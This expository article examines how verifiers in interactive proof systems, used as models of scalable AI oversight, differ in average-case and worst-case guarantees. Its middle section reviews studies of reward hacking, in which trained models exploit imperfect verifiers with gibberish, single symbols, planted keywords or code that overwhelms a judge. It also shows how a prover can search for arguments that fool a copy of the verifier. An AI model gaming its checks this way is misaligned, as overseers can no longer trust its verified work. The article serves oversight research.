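# Worst-case and average-case guarantees for verifiers in interactive proof systems

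## What mean accuracy, completeness and soundness each promise

In an interactive proof system, a verifier checks a claim by exchanging messages with a prover, then accepts or rejects it. The prover has more computing power than the verifier and tries to get the claim accepted whether or not it is true, so the verifier has no reason to trust the prover. The verifier, by contrast, follows its procedure faithfully. Complexity theorists have studied these systems since 1985. More recently, AI safety researchers have used them to model how a person, or a small AI system that people have grounds to trust, could check the work of a far more capable AI system.

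People may want a verifier to be right about nearly all the claims that come up in practice. Mean accuracy measures this as the share of correct verdicts over inputs drawn from a stated distribution, with stated provers. People may also want a worst-case guarantee, which limits how often any prover can fool the verifier on any claim, including one chosen because the verifier handles it badly. A verifier with excellent mean accuracy may have no such guarantee.

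In an example from *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), the prover is a powerful AI system that writes programs to order. It can solve every task, but its methods are too inscrutable for anyone to trust its programs without checking them. The verifier is a weaker model that people trust but that could not have written the programs itself. The input is a specification together with the code, and the verifier has to decide whether to accept the claim that the code satisfies the specification. Before deciding, it can question the prover, for instance about what a certain function returns when its list is empty. A wrong program may look very much like a right one. When Hammond and Adam-Day planted bugs in correct programs for their experiments, the median bug took seven single-character edits. The general problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot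 fully check directly is called scalable oversight.

The underlying definitions are much older than this use of them. Leshkowitz (2022), in *Round Complexity Versus Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs*, credits interactive proofs to two separate 1985 publications, one by Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff and the other by László Babai. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff wanted a procedure that could prove true theorems but not false ones, with easy work for the verifier however long the prover had to compute. In Babai's version, unlike theirs, the verifier shows the prover every random choice it makes.

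### Loss on one input and loss over many

Two runs of the same exchange on the same input can end in different verdicts, because the verifier makes random choices and because language models sample their words. One such run is a rollout. What a verifier does on an input is therefore a matter of probability, and the basic quantity, for a fixed verifier and a fixed prover, is the per-input loss:

ℓ(x) = the probability, over rollouts, that the verdict on input x is wrong.

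Hammond and Adam-Day summarise it in two ways:

expected loss = the mean of ℓ(x) when x comes from a distribution P

worst-case loss = the maximum of ℓ(x) over all inputs x

Mean accuracy is one minus the expected loss. Since a mean cannot exceed a maximum, a bound on the worst-case loss also bounds the expected loss under every distribution. A bound on the expected loss implies very little about the worst-case loss. If the expected loss is 1%, the verifier is always wrong on at most 1% of inputs drawn from the distribution, and wrong at least half the time on at most 2%. But any particular input could be one of these, and inputs that the distribution never produces do not affect the expected loss. Hammond and Adam-Day treat both losses as possible training objectives. They note that machine learning nearly always uses the expected loss, but that for safety-critical systems one would ideally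 minimise the worst-case loss.

### Completeness and soundness

The classical theory does not use a single loss. It splits the verifier's duties according to whether the claim is true, and treats the prover differently in the two cases. In the form that Hammond and Adam-Day take over from the older literature, a proof system has two error parameters, ε_c and ε_s:

- Completeness: on every true claim, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − ε_c when it talks to the honest prover.
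- Soundness: on every false claim, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever prover it talks to.

The soundness error is the smallest ε_s for which the soundness condition holds, which is the highest probability with which any prover can make the verifier accept a false claim. Textbooks use different constants. *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2007) requires the verifier to always accept true claims and to reject false ones with probability at least one half. *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) requires a probability of at least two thirds for both. The choice matters little, as explained below.

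Hammond and Adam-Day require only that ε_c + ε_s be less than 1. A verifier that ignores everything it is given and accepts with fixed probability q would not meet this requirement. It rejects true claims with probability 1 − q and accepts false ones with probability q, so its two errors add up to exactly 1. To meet the requirement, a verifier must therefore do better than a weighted coin on every input.

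Completeness needs only one good prover, whereas soundness must hold against every prover. Suppose the code is correct, but the prover defends it badly or refuses to answer, and the verifier rejects it. Mean accuracy counts this as an error, but the proof system's guarantees still hold, because completeness covers only the honest prover. A verifier that depends on a prover's help will fail on true claims when it doesn't get that help. The error that matters for the worst prover is therefore accepting false claims.

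### What a guarantee ranges over

The input, the prover's strategy and the verifier's random choices (usually called coin tosses) vary from one rollout to the next. A guarantee can concern either the ordinary case or the worst case for the input, and likewise for the prover, which gives four combinations.

| | Given prover | Worst prover |
|---|---|---|
| **Average input** | Mean accuracy: how often the verdict is right on typical inputs, with the provers used in the test | How often a typical false claim gets through when the prover does its best to deceive |
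| **Worst input** | Worst-case loss with that prover; for true claims and the honest prover, this is what completeness limits | Soundness error: the best chance that any prover has with any false claim |

A test score on held-out data belongs in the top left cell. People often read it as though it belonged in the bottom right, which would require it to hold when both the inputs and the prover change. Searching for harder inputs with the same prover changes only the inputs, and testing a more deceptive prover on the old inputs changes only the prover. Hammond and Adam-Day's worst-case loss needs the same caution, because their ℓ(x) depends on the strategies of both players. The loss is measured with the prover that took part, so it bounds the soundness error only if no other prover would have caused a larger loss.

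All four cells average over the verifier's coin tosses. Arora and Barak state that the error probability in the definition of soundness comes from these coins alone and holds regardless of the prover's strategy. An average over coins is much safer to rely on than an average over inputs, because the verifier tosses its own coins afresh in each run and no opponent can influence them. Whoever supplies the inputs may have reasons to depart from the distribution used in the test.

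One could also require that the verifier never accept a false claim, whatever the outcome of its coin tosses, but Goldreich shows that interaction would then add nothing to a written proof. If the verifier makes no random choices, the prover can predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance for the verifier to read. Even if the verifier does toss coins, a soundness error of exactly zero means that every claim the system can establish already has a short written proof that the verifier could check alone. (The class of problems with such proofs is NP.) Interactive proofs can therefore do more than written ones only if they allow some small chance of accepting a false claim.

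### Two verifiers, and what repetition does for them

Suppose two verifiers have error rates that don't depend on what the prover does. Verifier A errs with probability 5% on every input. Verifier B is always wrong on 1% of inputs and always right on the rest. B has the higher mean accuracy, 99% against 95%, but its worst-case error rate is 100%, compared with 5% for A.

If A and B each run 21 times on the same input, with fresh coins each time, we can take the majority verdict of each. A's majority verdict is wrong only if at least 11 of its runs err, which by the binomial formula has a probability of about one in a billion. Since this holds on every input, A's worst-case loss and expected loss both fall from 5% to about that level. B gives the same verdict all 21 times, so it is still always wrong on the same 1% of inputs, and A now also has the higher mean accuracy.

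Repetition removes error that comes from the verifier's random coins, but not error caused by the input itself. Real verifiers will mostly fall between A and B, and on some inputs repetition makes errors more likely. If a verifier errs 60% of the time on a certain program, the majority verdict of 21 runs is more consistent but wrong about 83% of the time.

This cannot happen in a proof system with a soundness guarantee, provided that the votes are counted with a suitable threshold. Completeness and soundness together ensure that the verifier accepts the honest prover on every true claim more often than it accepts any prover on a false one. Suppose that the verifier accepts true claims at least 70% of the time and false ones at most 60% of the time. A simple majority would let many false claims through, but accepting only when more than 65% of the runs accept brings both errors below 1% after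 a thousand runs. With Arora and Barak's constants of two thirds and one third, a simple majority is enough, and the error shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. The exact constants in the definition therefore matter little, as long as there is a fixed gap between them that holds on every input.

### Proving that two graphs differ

The standard first example of a protocol with such a gap works like a blind tasting. Arora and Barak describe someone who claims she can tell Coke from Pepsi. Her friend pours the two drinks into unmarked cups in a random order, out of her sight, and she says which is which. If she cannot taste the difference, she will be right half the time, so after 50 correct answers in a row her friend has good reason to believe her.

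Suppose the drinks are replaced by two graphs. A graph is a set of points, some pairs of which are joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. Proving that two graphs are isomorphic is easy, because one can write down the relabelling. To prove that they are not, one would seemingly have to rule out every relabelling, and a graph with n points has n! of them. A weak verifier cannot, in general, work out the answer alone either. *Graph Isomorphism* (Xiao, Besançon and colleagues, 2025), in a revision of March 2026, still described the problem as having no known algorithm that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard of efficiency.

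A verifier that can question a prover can quickly check the claim that graphs G₁ and G₂ are not isomorphic. One round goes as follows.

1. The verifier secretly picks G₁ or G₂ by a fair coin toss, shuffles the labels of its points at random, and sends the shuffled graph H to the prover.
2. The prover answers with "1" or "2", according to which graph it takes H to have come from.
3. The verifier accepts if the answer matches its secret choice, and rejects otherwise.

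If the claim is true, H is isomorphic to exactly one of the two graphs, and a prover with enough computing power can always find out which, so completeness is perfect. If the claim is false, shuffling G₁ produces the same graphs, with the same frequencies, as shuffling G₂. For example, suppose G₁ is four points joined in a row, 1–2–3–4, and G₂ is the row 2–4–1–3. There are twelve ways to label a row of four points, and H is equally likely to be any of them whichever graph the verifier picked. H therefore carries no information about the secret choice, and every prover, however much computing power it has, is right with probability exactly one half on every isomorphic pair.

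A soundness error of one half is too high, so the verifier repeats the round and accepts only if every answer is right. The verifier tosses fresh coins each time, so nothing the prover learned in earlier rounds improves its next guess. Goldreich gives the general rule that k repetitions reduce the error to 2⁻ᵏ. After 20 rounds the error is about one in a million, while an honest prover still never fails. Wang (2025), in *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing Utilizing Low-degree Polynomials*, describes a similar protocol for checking that a given number is not a perfect square in modular arithmetic. The verifier disguises the results of m secret coin tosses, and a lying prover names all of them correctly with probability 1/2ᵐ.

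The guarantee holds against any prover, even one with unlimited computing power, but the verifier must toss fair coins, shuffle properly and keep its choice secret. A prover that could see the coin would give the right answer every time, raising the soundness error from one half to one. This protocol requires secrecy, but interactive proofs in general do not. Leshkowitz cites a construction by Goldwasser and Michael Sipser that turns any proof with hidden coins into one with open coins, and according to Arora and Barak it adds only two messages.

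Graphs also show how mean accuracy can overstate a verifier's reliability. Suppose two graphs on ten points are drawn at random, with a coin toss for each of the 45 possible lines in each graph. The chance that they are isomorphic is at most 10!/2⁴⁵, about one in ten million. A verifier that ignores the prover and accepts every claim of non-isomorphism is therefore wrong on at most about one random pair in ten million, which is about a tenth of the soundness error of the twenty-round protocol. But if someone deliberately submits isomorphic pairs, this verifier will accept all of them, while the protocol will accept about one in a million.

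## How a strategic prover exploits a small average error

A verifier that accepts every claim of non-isomorphism is almost always right on random pairs of graphs and always wrong on isomorphic pairs. Measured accuracy therefore depends on both the verifier and the distribution of cases, and a prover that gains from acceptance has a reason to change that distribution. Each case includes the claim and whatever the prover offers in support of it, so the prover can change the distribution through its choice of arguments even when someone else chooses the claims.

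### How far a change of cases can raise the error

Suppose that a verifier's mean error is e when cases come from a distribution P, and that the prover's behaviour produces a new distribution Q. If no case is more than C times as probable under Q as under P, the new mean error is at most Ce. The proof takes one line, with ℓ(x) again standing for the probability of a wrong verdict on case x:

mean error under Q = Σ Q(x)ℓ(x) ≤ Σ C·P(x)ℓ(x) = Ce

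In general, this cannot be improved. If the verifier is always wrong on 1% of cases and always right on the rest, a prover that makes those cases five times as common raises the error to 5%.

If e is 1%, the bound Ce reaches 100% when C is 100, and beyond that it no longer limits the error rate. A prover that can choose individual cases can make C far larger, because choosing case x with certainty multiplies its probability by 1/P(x). In the random draw of two ten-point graphs, any particular pair has probability 2⁻⁹⁰, so submitting one chosen pair corresponds to a C of about 10²⁷. A particular page of argument or fairly long program usually has an even lower probability, and if P never produces the chosen case, no finite C exists. To keep Ce small against such a prover, e would have to be far smaller than the probability of the rarest case. The verifier would then have to be right nearly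 always on every case, which is a worst-case guarantee.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) proves a related result for reward models, learned functions that score an AI system's behaviour. A sufficiently low test error guarantees that optimising the reward model will not go badly wrong. But a reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a system that falls far short of the best achievable reward, mainly because optimisation shifts the system's behaviour away from that data.

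### The arithmetic of search

A prover can exploit the verifier's errors without knowing where they are. Suppose a claim is false, 1% of wrong arguments for it pass, and the prover can draw arguments independently and test them on a copy of the verifier. The chance that at least one of n arguments passes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 tries and 99% for 500. The prover then submits an argument that passed. Cutting the pass rate to 0.1% makes the search only ten times longer, which is a small obstacle to a system that can produce arguments with little compute.

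Searching for an argument that fools a copy of the verifier helps the prover only if the same argument would also fool the real verifier. This requires the error to come from the argument itself. Search doesn't help in the graph protocol, because a prover that fools the copy has guessed some coin tosses correctly, and the real verifier will toss its coins again.

The assumption that tries are independent is less realistic. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that a third of the wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges, so asking another judge often repeats the mistake. Correct answers were also clustered. One model solved the average problem 27% of the time. If all problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have solved 96% of them, but the measured solve rates gave only 61%, because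 the model almost never solved about a third of the problems. Such clustering makes a search on a randomly assigned claim less likely to succeed than the simple formula suggests, but it helps a prover that can choose its claims. If every wrong argument passes for 1% of false claims and none passes for the rest, a prover with a randomly assigned claim succeeds 1% of the time however long it searches, while a prover that can choose the claim always succeeds.

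Someone who searches for a correct answer runs into the same false acceptances. Let p be the chance that a sampled answer is correct, and f the chance that a wrong one passes, and suppose for simplicity that every correct answer passes. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

p / (p + f(1 − p))

and Iyengar proves that drawing more samples and submitting a random accepted one can never bring the success rate above this ceiling. With f at 1%, the ceiling is 92% on a problem that the system solves one time in ten, but only 9% on a problem that it solves one time in a thousand. On the harder problem, a verifier that rejects 99% of wrong answers is wrong about ten of every eleven answers it accepts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same effect and reports it in practice too: the more attempts a model needed before an answer passed, the more often the accepted answer turned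 out to be wrong.

The pass rate f also depends on which prover produces the wrong answers. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests as the ground truth. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by the far stronger GPT-4o. A false-acceptance rate measured with a weak prover may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate with a stronger one.

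### Selection and training do the searching

A prover can exploit a verifier's errors without intending to deceive. In best-of-n selection, a system samples n answers and returns the one the verifier scores highest. It can return a given answer only if that answer is among the n samples, so selection raises the probability of any answer by at most a factor of n. The change-of-distribution bound then applies with C = n.

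*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far the selected answer falls short of a good one when the verifier gives graded scores. One part of the bound shrinks as the sample size n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The other part grows with the square root of the product of n and the verifier's mean squared error, and the paper constructs problems in which the shortfall grows at about that rate. Increasing n therefore helps up to a point and then may hurt, and that point can differ between questions.

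Reinforcement learning searches more persistently. The model being trained acts as the prover and produces several answers, the verifier scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. If a wrong answer passes by luck, the model will produce more like it, and further updates compound the effect. Developers often add a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. Under the usual form of this penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β). For rewards between 0 and 1, no probability can rise by more than a factor of exp(1/β). With β at 0.1, this factor is about 22,000, which is too large to give a useful bound when the verifier errs 1% of the time.

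*Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, reports this problem from using its own verifier as a reward. In tasks that called for a single write action, the agent learned to fill that action with increasingly complex code. The code overwhelmed the language model judging the result, which then accepted failures. An extra style check stopped this.

### What happened to true quality

An experimenter needs a second, better verifier that plays no part in the training to see whether optimisation improves anything besides the first verifier's score. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes an unusually clean case, in which an exact verifier scored every rollout while the model trained against degraded versions of it. Training on the exact score raised performance on held-out tasks from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 in 150 steps. With one of the degraded verifiers, the score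 used for training reached 0.940 while the exact score fell to 0.667. The held-out set had only 96 tasks, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the gap between the two scores is much too large to be noise.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested whether a more accurate verifier makes a better training signal. Their mathematics verifier applied fixed rules, then used a small language model to recheck the answers the rules rejected. Fine-tuning improved this language model on test data. It accepted 62% of correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But after about 450 iterations of training a model against the improved verifier, the reward rose sharply while the score from GPT-4o, the reference, fell steeply. The model being trained was submitting a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long runs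 of gibberish.

The same verifier without the fine-tuning caused no such collapse, and the best model trained with it averaged 57.3% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.6% for the best model trained with the fine-tuned verifier. It was still vulnerable, though, accepting 23.6% of the empty symbols that the experimenters fed it directly. They suspect the model in training was too weak to discover this. Another type of verifier, which gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of the reference score throughout.

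In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced verifier errors on arithmetic problems with known answers. One verifier accepted any answer close enough to the correct one. Its false-acceptance rate climbed to nearly 100% by about step 50 of training, and learning stalled because almost every answer earned the full reward. They then changed the verifier to accept close answers on only one side of the correct one. This version made strictly fewer errors at the start, but training against it led to a worse final result.

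Other verifiers in the study accepted any output that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it before mostly correct working, and its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained with an exact verifier. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code with an invented result, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. The outcome depended on how often the model already used the word and whether the habits that came with it helped or hurt accuracy. The initial average error rate measures neither of these.

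Open-ended questions have no exact answer to check against, so developers often have a model judge grade responses with a checklist. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical questions with either a weak or a strong judge. Before training, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three leading models on 82.9% of checklist items, and the strong judge on 92.1%. At each checkpoint, they measured how many of the items newly credited by the judge were rejected by the whole panel. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65%, and the model's score on a separate medical test peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the test score kept rising. The better verifier helped a great deal, but judges working without the checklist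 still preferred the untrained model's answers. This suggests a fault in the checklist that a better judge would not fix.

Selecting among candidates can do similar damage even without training, though the average effect may be mild. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports on robot controllers that choose among candidate actions. Over all 60 test cases, going from one candidate to 75 with an imperfect verifier raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered safety violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect verifier, the figures would have been 49.8% and 4.5%. In one group of tasks, which the experimenters chose because it showed the effect strongly, going from 30 candidates to 75 lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%.

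Many verifier errors do little harm. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies and concluded that the frequency of an error matters less than whether the model in training can learn to trigger it. Random errors usually just delay learning. In one study, a model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. The key condition in the theory of such errors is that the rates of false acceptance and false rejection add up to less than 1. Hammond and Adam-Day place a similar condition on a proof system, but the condition here concerns only averages over errors that the model cannot influence.

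Even errors that depend on the answer can be harmless if the model doesn't learn to exploit them during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a run on short programming problems whose tests accepted some wrong programs. This inflated the training reward, but accuracy on other problems did not suffer, and false acceptances did not increase over 800 steps. They also cite a model judge that did lead to collapse, in five of ten runs on mathematics problems, mostly because the trained models had learned that it accepted empty answers. Fine-tuning the judge on the inputs it had wrongly accepted prevented these collapses, but a new search still found inputs that the fine-tuned judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

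### Is worst-case analysis too pessimistic?

A guarantee against every prover on every input may seem unnecessary when there is no adversary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection in an exchange with the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, which is reprinted in *Can noise have power?*, a post on the forum Less Wrong. He argued that "the worst case" is a misleading name for the assumption that the environment is a hostile superintelligence that knows everything about your method except its random bits. Where there is no such opponent, he thought one should choose a probability distribution for the environment and do as well as possible on that. According to a comment in the thread, his original article accepted the hostile assumption for cryptography and other settings with a real adversary.

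Aaronson granted that theorists make this assumption, but said they do so because they don't presume to know which inputs will come up, not because they believe in the opponent. He gave an example of a random method that works without that knowledge. Someone receives n bits, of which either one third or two thirds are ones, and has to say which. A method without randomness may have to read 2n/3 + 1 of them, which is just over two million if n is three million. Reading about a hundred bits at random positions gives the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, however the bits are arranged. If the distribution of inputs were known, some fixed method would do at least as well on average as the random one. Yudkowsky's position depends on knowing that distribution, and Aaronson called this "an enormous 'once'", since programmers usually have only a vague idea of what a typical input will be.

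One commenter doubted that bad inputs arise only when an adversary chooses them. Without random choices, the sorting algorithm quicksort takes about n log n steps on average but n² on its worst inputs, which include partly sorted lists, and such lists are not unusual. More generally, the worst input for a given program always has a short description, namely "the worst input of length n for this program". If real inputs tend to have short descriptions, worst cases will come up much more often than they would among random strings.

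When a verifier's verdicts steer selection or training, there is little reason to rely on a known distribution. Developers measure accuracy before the optimisation, which then shifts the distribution towards whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. Predicting the new distribution would require knowing where the errors are, and a developer who knew that would correct them. Treating the prover as an adversary is reasonable even if nothing in the system has hostile aims, because optimisation puts the same pressure on the verifier as an adversary would.

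The prover in the definition of soundness finds every flaw, but a training run is a much weaker adversary. The leaky programming tests and the verifier whose weakness went undiscovered both held up during training without a worst-case guarantee. But nobody could have predicted this from their error rates, and a stronger model might have found more of the flaws.

If the amount of search has a known limit, the change-of-distribution bound supports a position between the two. A verifier that errs on 0.1% of a system's unselected answers will err on at most 1% after best-of-10 selection, whatever the pattern of its errors. Huang, Block and colleagues propose a sampling method that caps how far the probability of any answer can rise, so its guarantee does not weaken as the number of samples grows. Such a cap protects the verifier only if it covers all the search. It does not cover a prover that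 has already tested its arguments on a copy of the verifier, or a user who submits the one claim that the verifier gets wrong.

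## How interaction produces a guarantee for every input

Limiting the prover's search does not protect a verifier from someone who already knows an input the verifier gets wrong. Protocol designers avoid this problem by making the verifier's errors depend on its own coin tosses instead of on the input. The simplest method needs no prover, only a program that is correct on most inputs.

### Correcting a program that is usually right

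Suppose a program P is meant to compute a linear function f, which is one where f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). An example is multiplying by 5 in arithmetic modulo 101, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 100. P is wrong on a fraction e of inputs, always the same ones, and nobody knows which they are. To find f(x), pick r at random from all possible inputs, run P on x + r and on r, and subtract:

P(x + r) − P(r)

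Suppose P gives the wrong answer for x = 10, where the right answer is 50. If r happens to be 37, P has to multiply 47 by 5, which gives 33 modulo 101, and 37 by 5, which gives 84. The difference is −51, which is 50 modulo 101, so the result is right even though P gives the wrong answer for 10 itself.

Since r is uniformly random, x + r is also uniformly random, whatever x is. Each of the two runs therefore errs with probability e, so the chance that at least one errs is at most 2e. If neither errs, the difference is f(x). So the method is right with probability at least 1 − 2e on every input, including those that P always gets wrong.

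Repetition did not help a verifier that was always wrong on the same 1% of inputs. But if a program that computes a linear function has the same fault, it can be converted into one that uses fresh random coins on each run and errs with probability at most 2% on any input. The majority answer from 21 runs is then wrong less than once in ten trillion times.

This technique, self-correction, comes from *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994). *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) gives an example where the program P errs on a fifth of its inputs. A single try may then fail two fifths of the time, but a majority vote over enough tries still gives the right answer with high probability. For multiplication modulo R, the method splits both factors at random and adds four products. If P errs on at most one input in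 16, all four products are right at least three quarters of the time. By Warmbrand's formula, 166 repetitions then reduce the chance of a wrong answer to one in a million.

One still has to know that P is usually right. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum test P against itself, because a second program written for comparison may contain the same mistake. They check on random pairs that P(x₁ + x₂) equals P(x₁) + P(x₂). A program that always returns zero would pass this check, so they also check that the output changes by the right amount when the input increases by one. For modular multiplication, the two checks together almost always pass a program that errs on at most one input in 864 and almost always fail one that errs on more than one input in 16. Programs with error rates in between may pass or fail.

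Self-correction works only if P's answer to each question doesn't depend on the other questions. A prover that saw both x + r and r could subtract r to recover x, then change one answer to make the result wrong. The method therefore protects against a faulty program but not against a prover that adapts its answers to the other questions.

### Polynomials and the permanent

The same idea extends from linear functions to polynomials. Redlich and Saraf (2007), in *Lecture 16*, their notes on a course by Madhu Sudan, credit the extension to Beaver and Feigenbaum and to Lipton. Suppose f is a polynomial of degree d in many variables over a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the numbers modulo a prime. A program computes f correctly on all but a fraction e of inputs, and we want the value of f at a particular point a.

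1. Pick a random point b and consider the line of points a + tb, where t runs through the field.
2. Run the program at t = 1, 2, …, d + 1. Each of these points is uniformly random on its own, so the chance that any of the answers is wrong is at most (d + 1)e.
3. Along the line, f is a polynomial of degree at most d in the single variable t, and d + 1 values determine such a polynomial completely. Work it out and read off its value at t = 0, which is f(a).

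With d = 1 the bound is 2e, as in the linear case. The best-known application is the permanent of a matrix, which has the same terms as the determinant but adds them all instead of subtracting half of them. If an n × n table has a 1 wherever a person can do a job and a 0 elsewhere, its permanent is the number of ways to give each person a different job they can do. Computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. But the permanent of an n × n matrix is a polynomial of degree only n in its entries. A program that is right on 99% of random 10 × 10 matrices therefore yields a method that is right at least 89% of the time on every such matrix, and repeating the method and taking the most common answer makes the chance of error as small as desired.

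For the permanent, then, a good average-case guarantee implies a good worst-case guarantee, if the average is over the right distribution. The points a + tb are matrices with random entries from the whole field, so a program's accuracy on matrices of zeros and ones is not evidence that the method works.

Few problems are likely to be so convenient. In *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2005) proved that if any NP-complete problem (one of the hardest in NP) had a self-corrector that chose all its questions in advance, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. The hierarchy is an infinite sequence of apparently ever larger classes of problems, and most complexity theorists think such a collapse is very unlikely.

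### Sumcheck, round by round

Self-correction needs a program that is usually right, but the sumcheck protocol's guarantee holds even if the prover can lie at any point. Work on self-correction inspired the protocol for the permanent in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992), and sumcheck grew out of that protocol.

The prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial g over every way of setting its m variables to 0 or 1. The sum has 2ᵐ terms, too many for the verifier to add up, but the verifier can compute g at any single point.

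1. The prover sends a polynomial in the first variable alone. It is supposed to be g summed over all the 0/1 settings of the other variables.
2. The verifier checks that the degree is not too high and that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum.
3. The verifier draws a random element of the field, tells the prover, and puts it into the polynomial in place of the first variable. The result becomes the new claimed sum, for a polynomial with one variable fewer.
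4. They do the same for each remaining variable. In the end every variable has a random value, and the verifier computes g at that point and compares it with the last claimed value.

MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) include a worked example with the polynomial x + y modulo 7. Its values at the four 0/1 points are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the true sum is 4. The table compares an honest prover with one that claims the sum is 5. In both cases the verifier draws 5 and then 3, as in the notes.

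| Step | Honest prover | Lying prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 4 | 5 |
| First polynomial sent | 2x + 1 | 3x + 1 |
| Check: values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 3 = 4, passes | 1 + 4 = 5, passes |
| Verifier draws x = 5; new claimed sum | 4 | 2 |
| Second polynomial sent | y + 5 | 4y + 6 |
| Check: values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 6 = 4, passes | 6 + 3 = 2, passes |
| Verifier draws y = 3; last claimed value | 1 | 4 |
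| Verifier computes 5 + 3 | 1, accepts | 1, rejects |

The lying prover cannot send the true first polynomial, 2x + 1, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4 instead of 5. It has to send a different one, and two different straight lines meet in at most one point. Here it sent 3x + 1, which agrees with 2x + 1 only at x = 0. If the verifier had drawn 0, the new claim would have been true, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. The verifier drew 5, so the prover had to defend another false sum. In the second round, the false polynomial agreed with the true one only at y = 2. A lying prover therefore has a one-in-seven chance that the verifier draws the point of agreement in the first round and, if that fails, the same chance in the second, so it succeeds with probability 13/49, or about 27%.

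The general bound follows in the same way. Suppose that the claimed sum is false at the start of a round. If the prover sends the true polynomial, the check fails at once. If it sends a false one, the difference between the two is a polynomial of degree at most d that is not zero everywhere, so it equals zero at no more than d points. The random draw hits one of these with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. Otherwise the next claim is false as well. A claim that is still false after the last round concerns a single value of g, which the verifier computes for itself. To get a false sum accepted, the prover must therefore be lucky in at least one of the m rounds, which gives

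soundness error ≤ m·d / |F|

For three variables of degree 2, this is 6/101, about 6%, in a field of 101 elements, and about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ in a field of about 2⁶¹ elements. The larger field adds very little work for the verifier, since each number takes 61 bits instead of seven. The work also grows slowly with the number of variables. With 100 variables of degree 2, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, but the verifier checks only 100 short polynomials and computes g once. Its error in the larger field is still below 10⁻¹⁶.

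The bound is the same for every polynomial of the given size and every false sum, so an adversary gains nothing by choosing the input. Unlike the graph protocol, sumcheck does not require the verifier to hide its coins, but the messages must alternate so that the prover commits to each polynomial before it sees the next draw. If the lying prover had known that the first draw would be 5, it could have sent 5x. The values of 5x at 0 and 1 add up to 5, as the prover's claim requires, and its value at 5 is 4, the same as the true polynomial's.

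Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, proved this bound in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They were concerned about mistakes in related systems. The stated cheating probability for one published proof system was too low, and another system, used by the cryptocurrency Zcash, was insecure because its public set-up data contained too much information. A worst-case guarantee can therefore fail because of a mistake in its derivation or in the set-up, and testing on ordinary inputs may not reveal the mistake.

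### From logic to arithmetic

Many questions can be expressed as sums of polynomials. In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund describe how to translate a logical formula into a polynomial. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0, "A and B" becomes A × B, and "not A" becomes 1 − A. Rewriting "A or B" using "and" and "not" gives A + B − AB. The sum of this polynomial over the four 0/1 settings of A and B is 3, which is the number of ways to make "A or B" true. To prove that a long formula can never be true, a prover can use sumcheck to show that the corresponding sum is zero. The field must be large enough that a nonzero count cannot wrap round to zero.

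After the translation, the verifier can also ask about points that have no logical meaning. For example, A + B − AB, the polynomial for "A or B", has a value at A = 5 and B = 3, even though "5 or 3" is neither true nor false. These extra points help when two formulas differ in only one of 2ᵐ cases. Testing random cases may almost never find that one, but the formulas' polynomials differ at nearly every point of a large field, so a single random point will probably reveal the difference.

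Lund and colleagues recall that theorists had generally believed interactive proofs could do little more than written ones. Their protocol showed that a prover can convince a weak verifier, for instance, that a given graph cannot be coloured with three colours so that joined points always differ. Adi Shamir then extended the technique to all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists already knew that every problem with an interactive proof lies in PSPACE, so the two classes are equal (IP = PSPACE).

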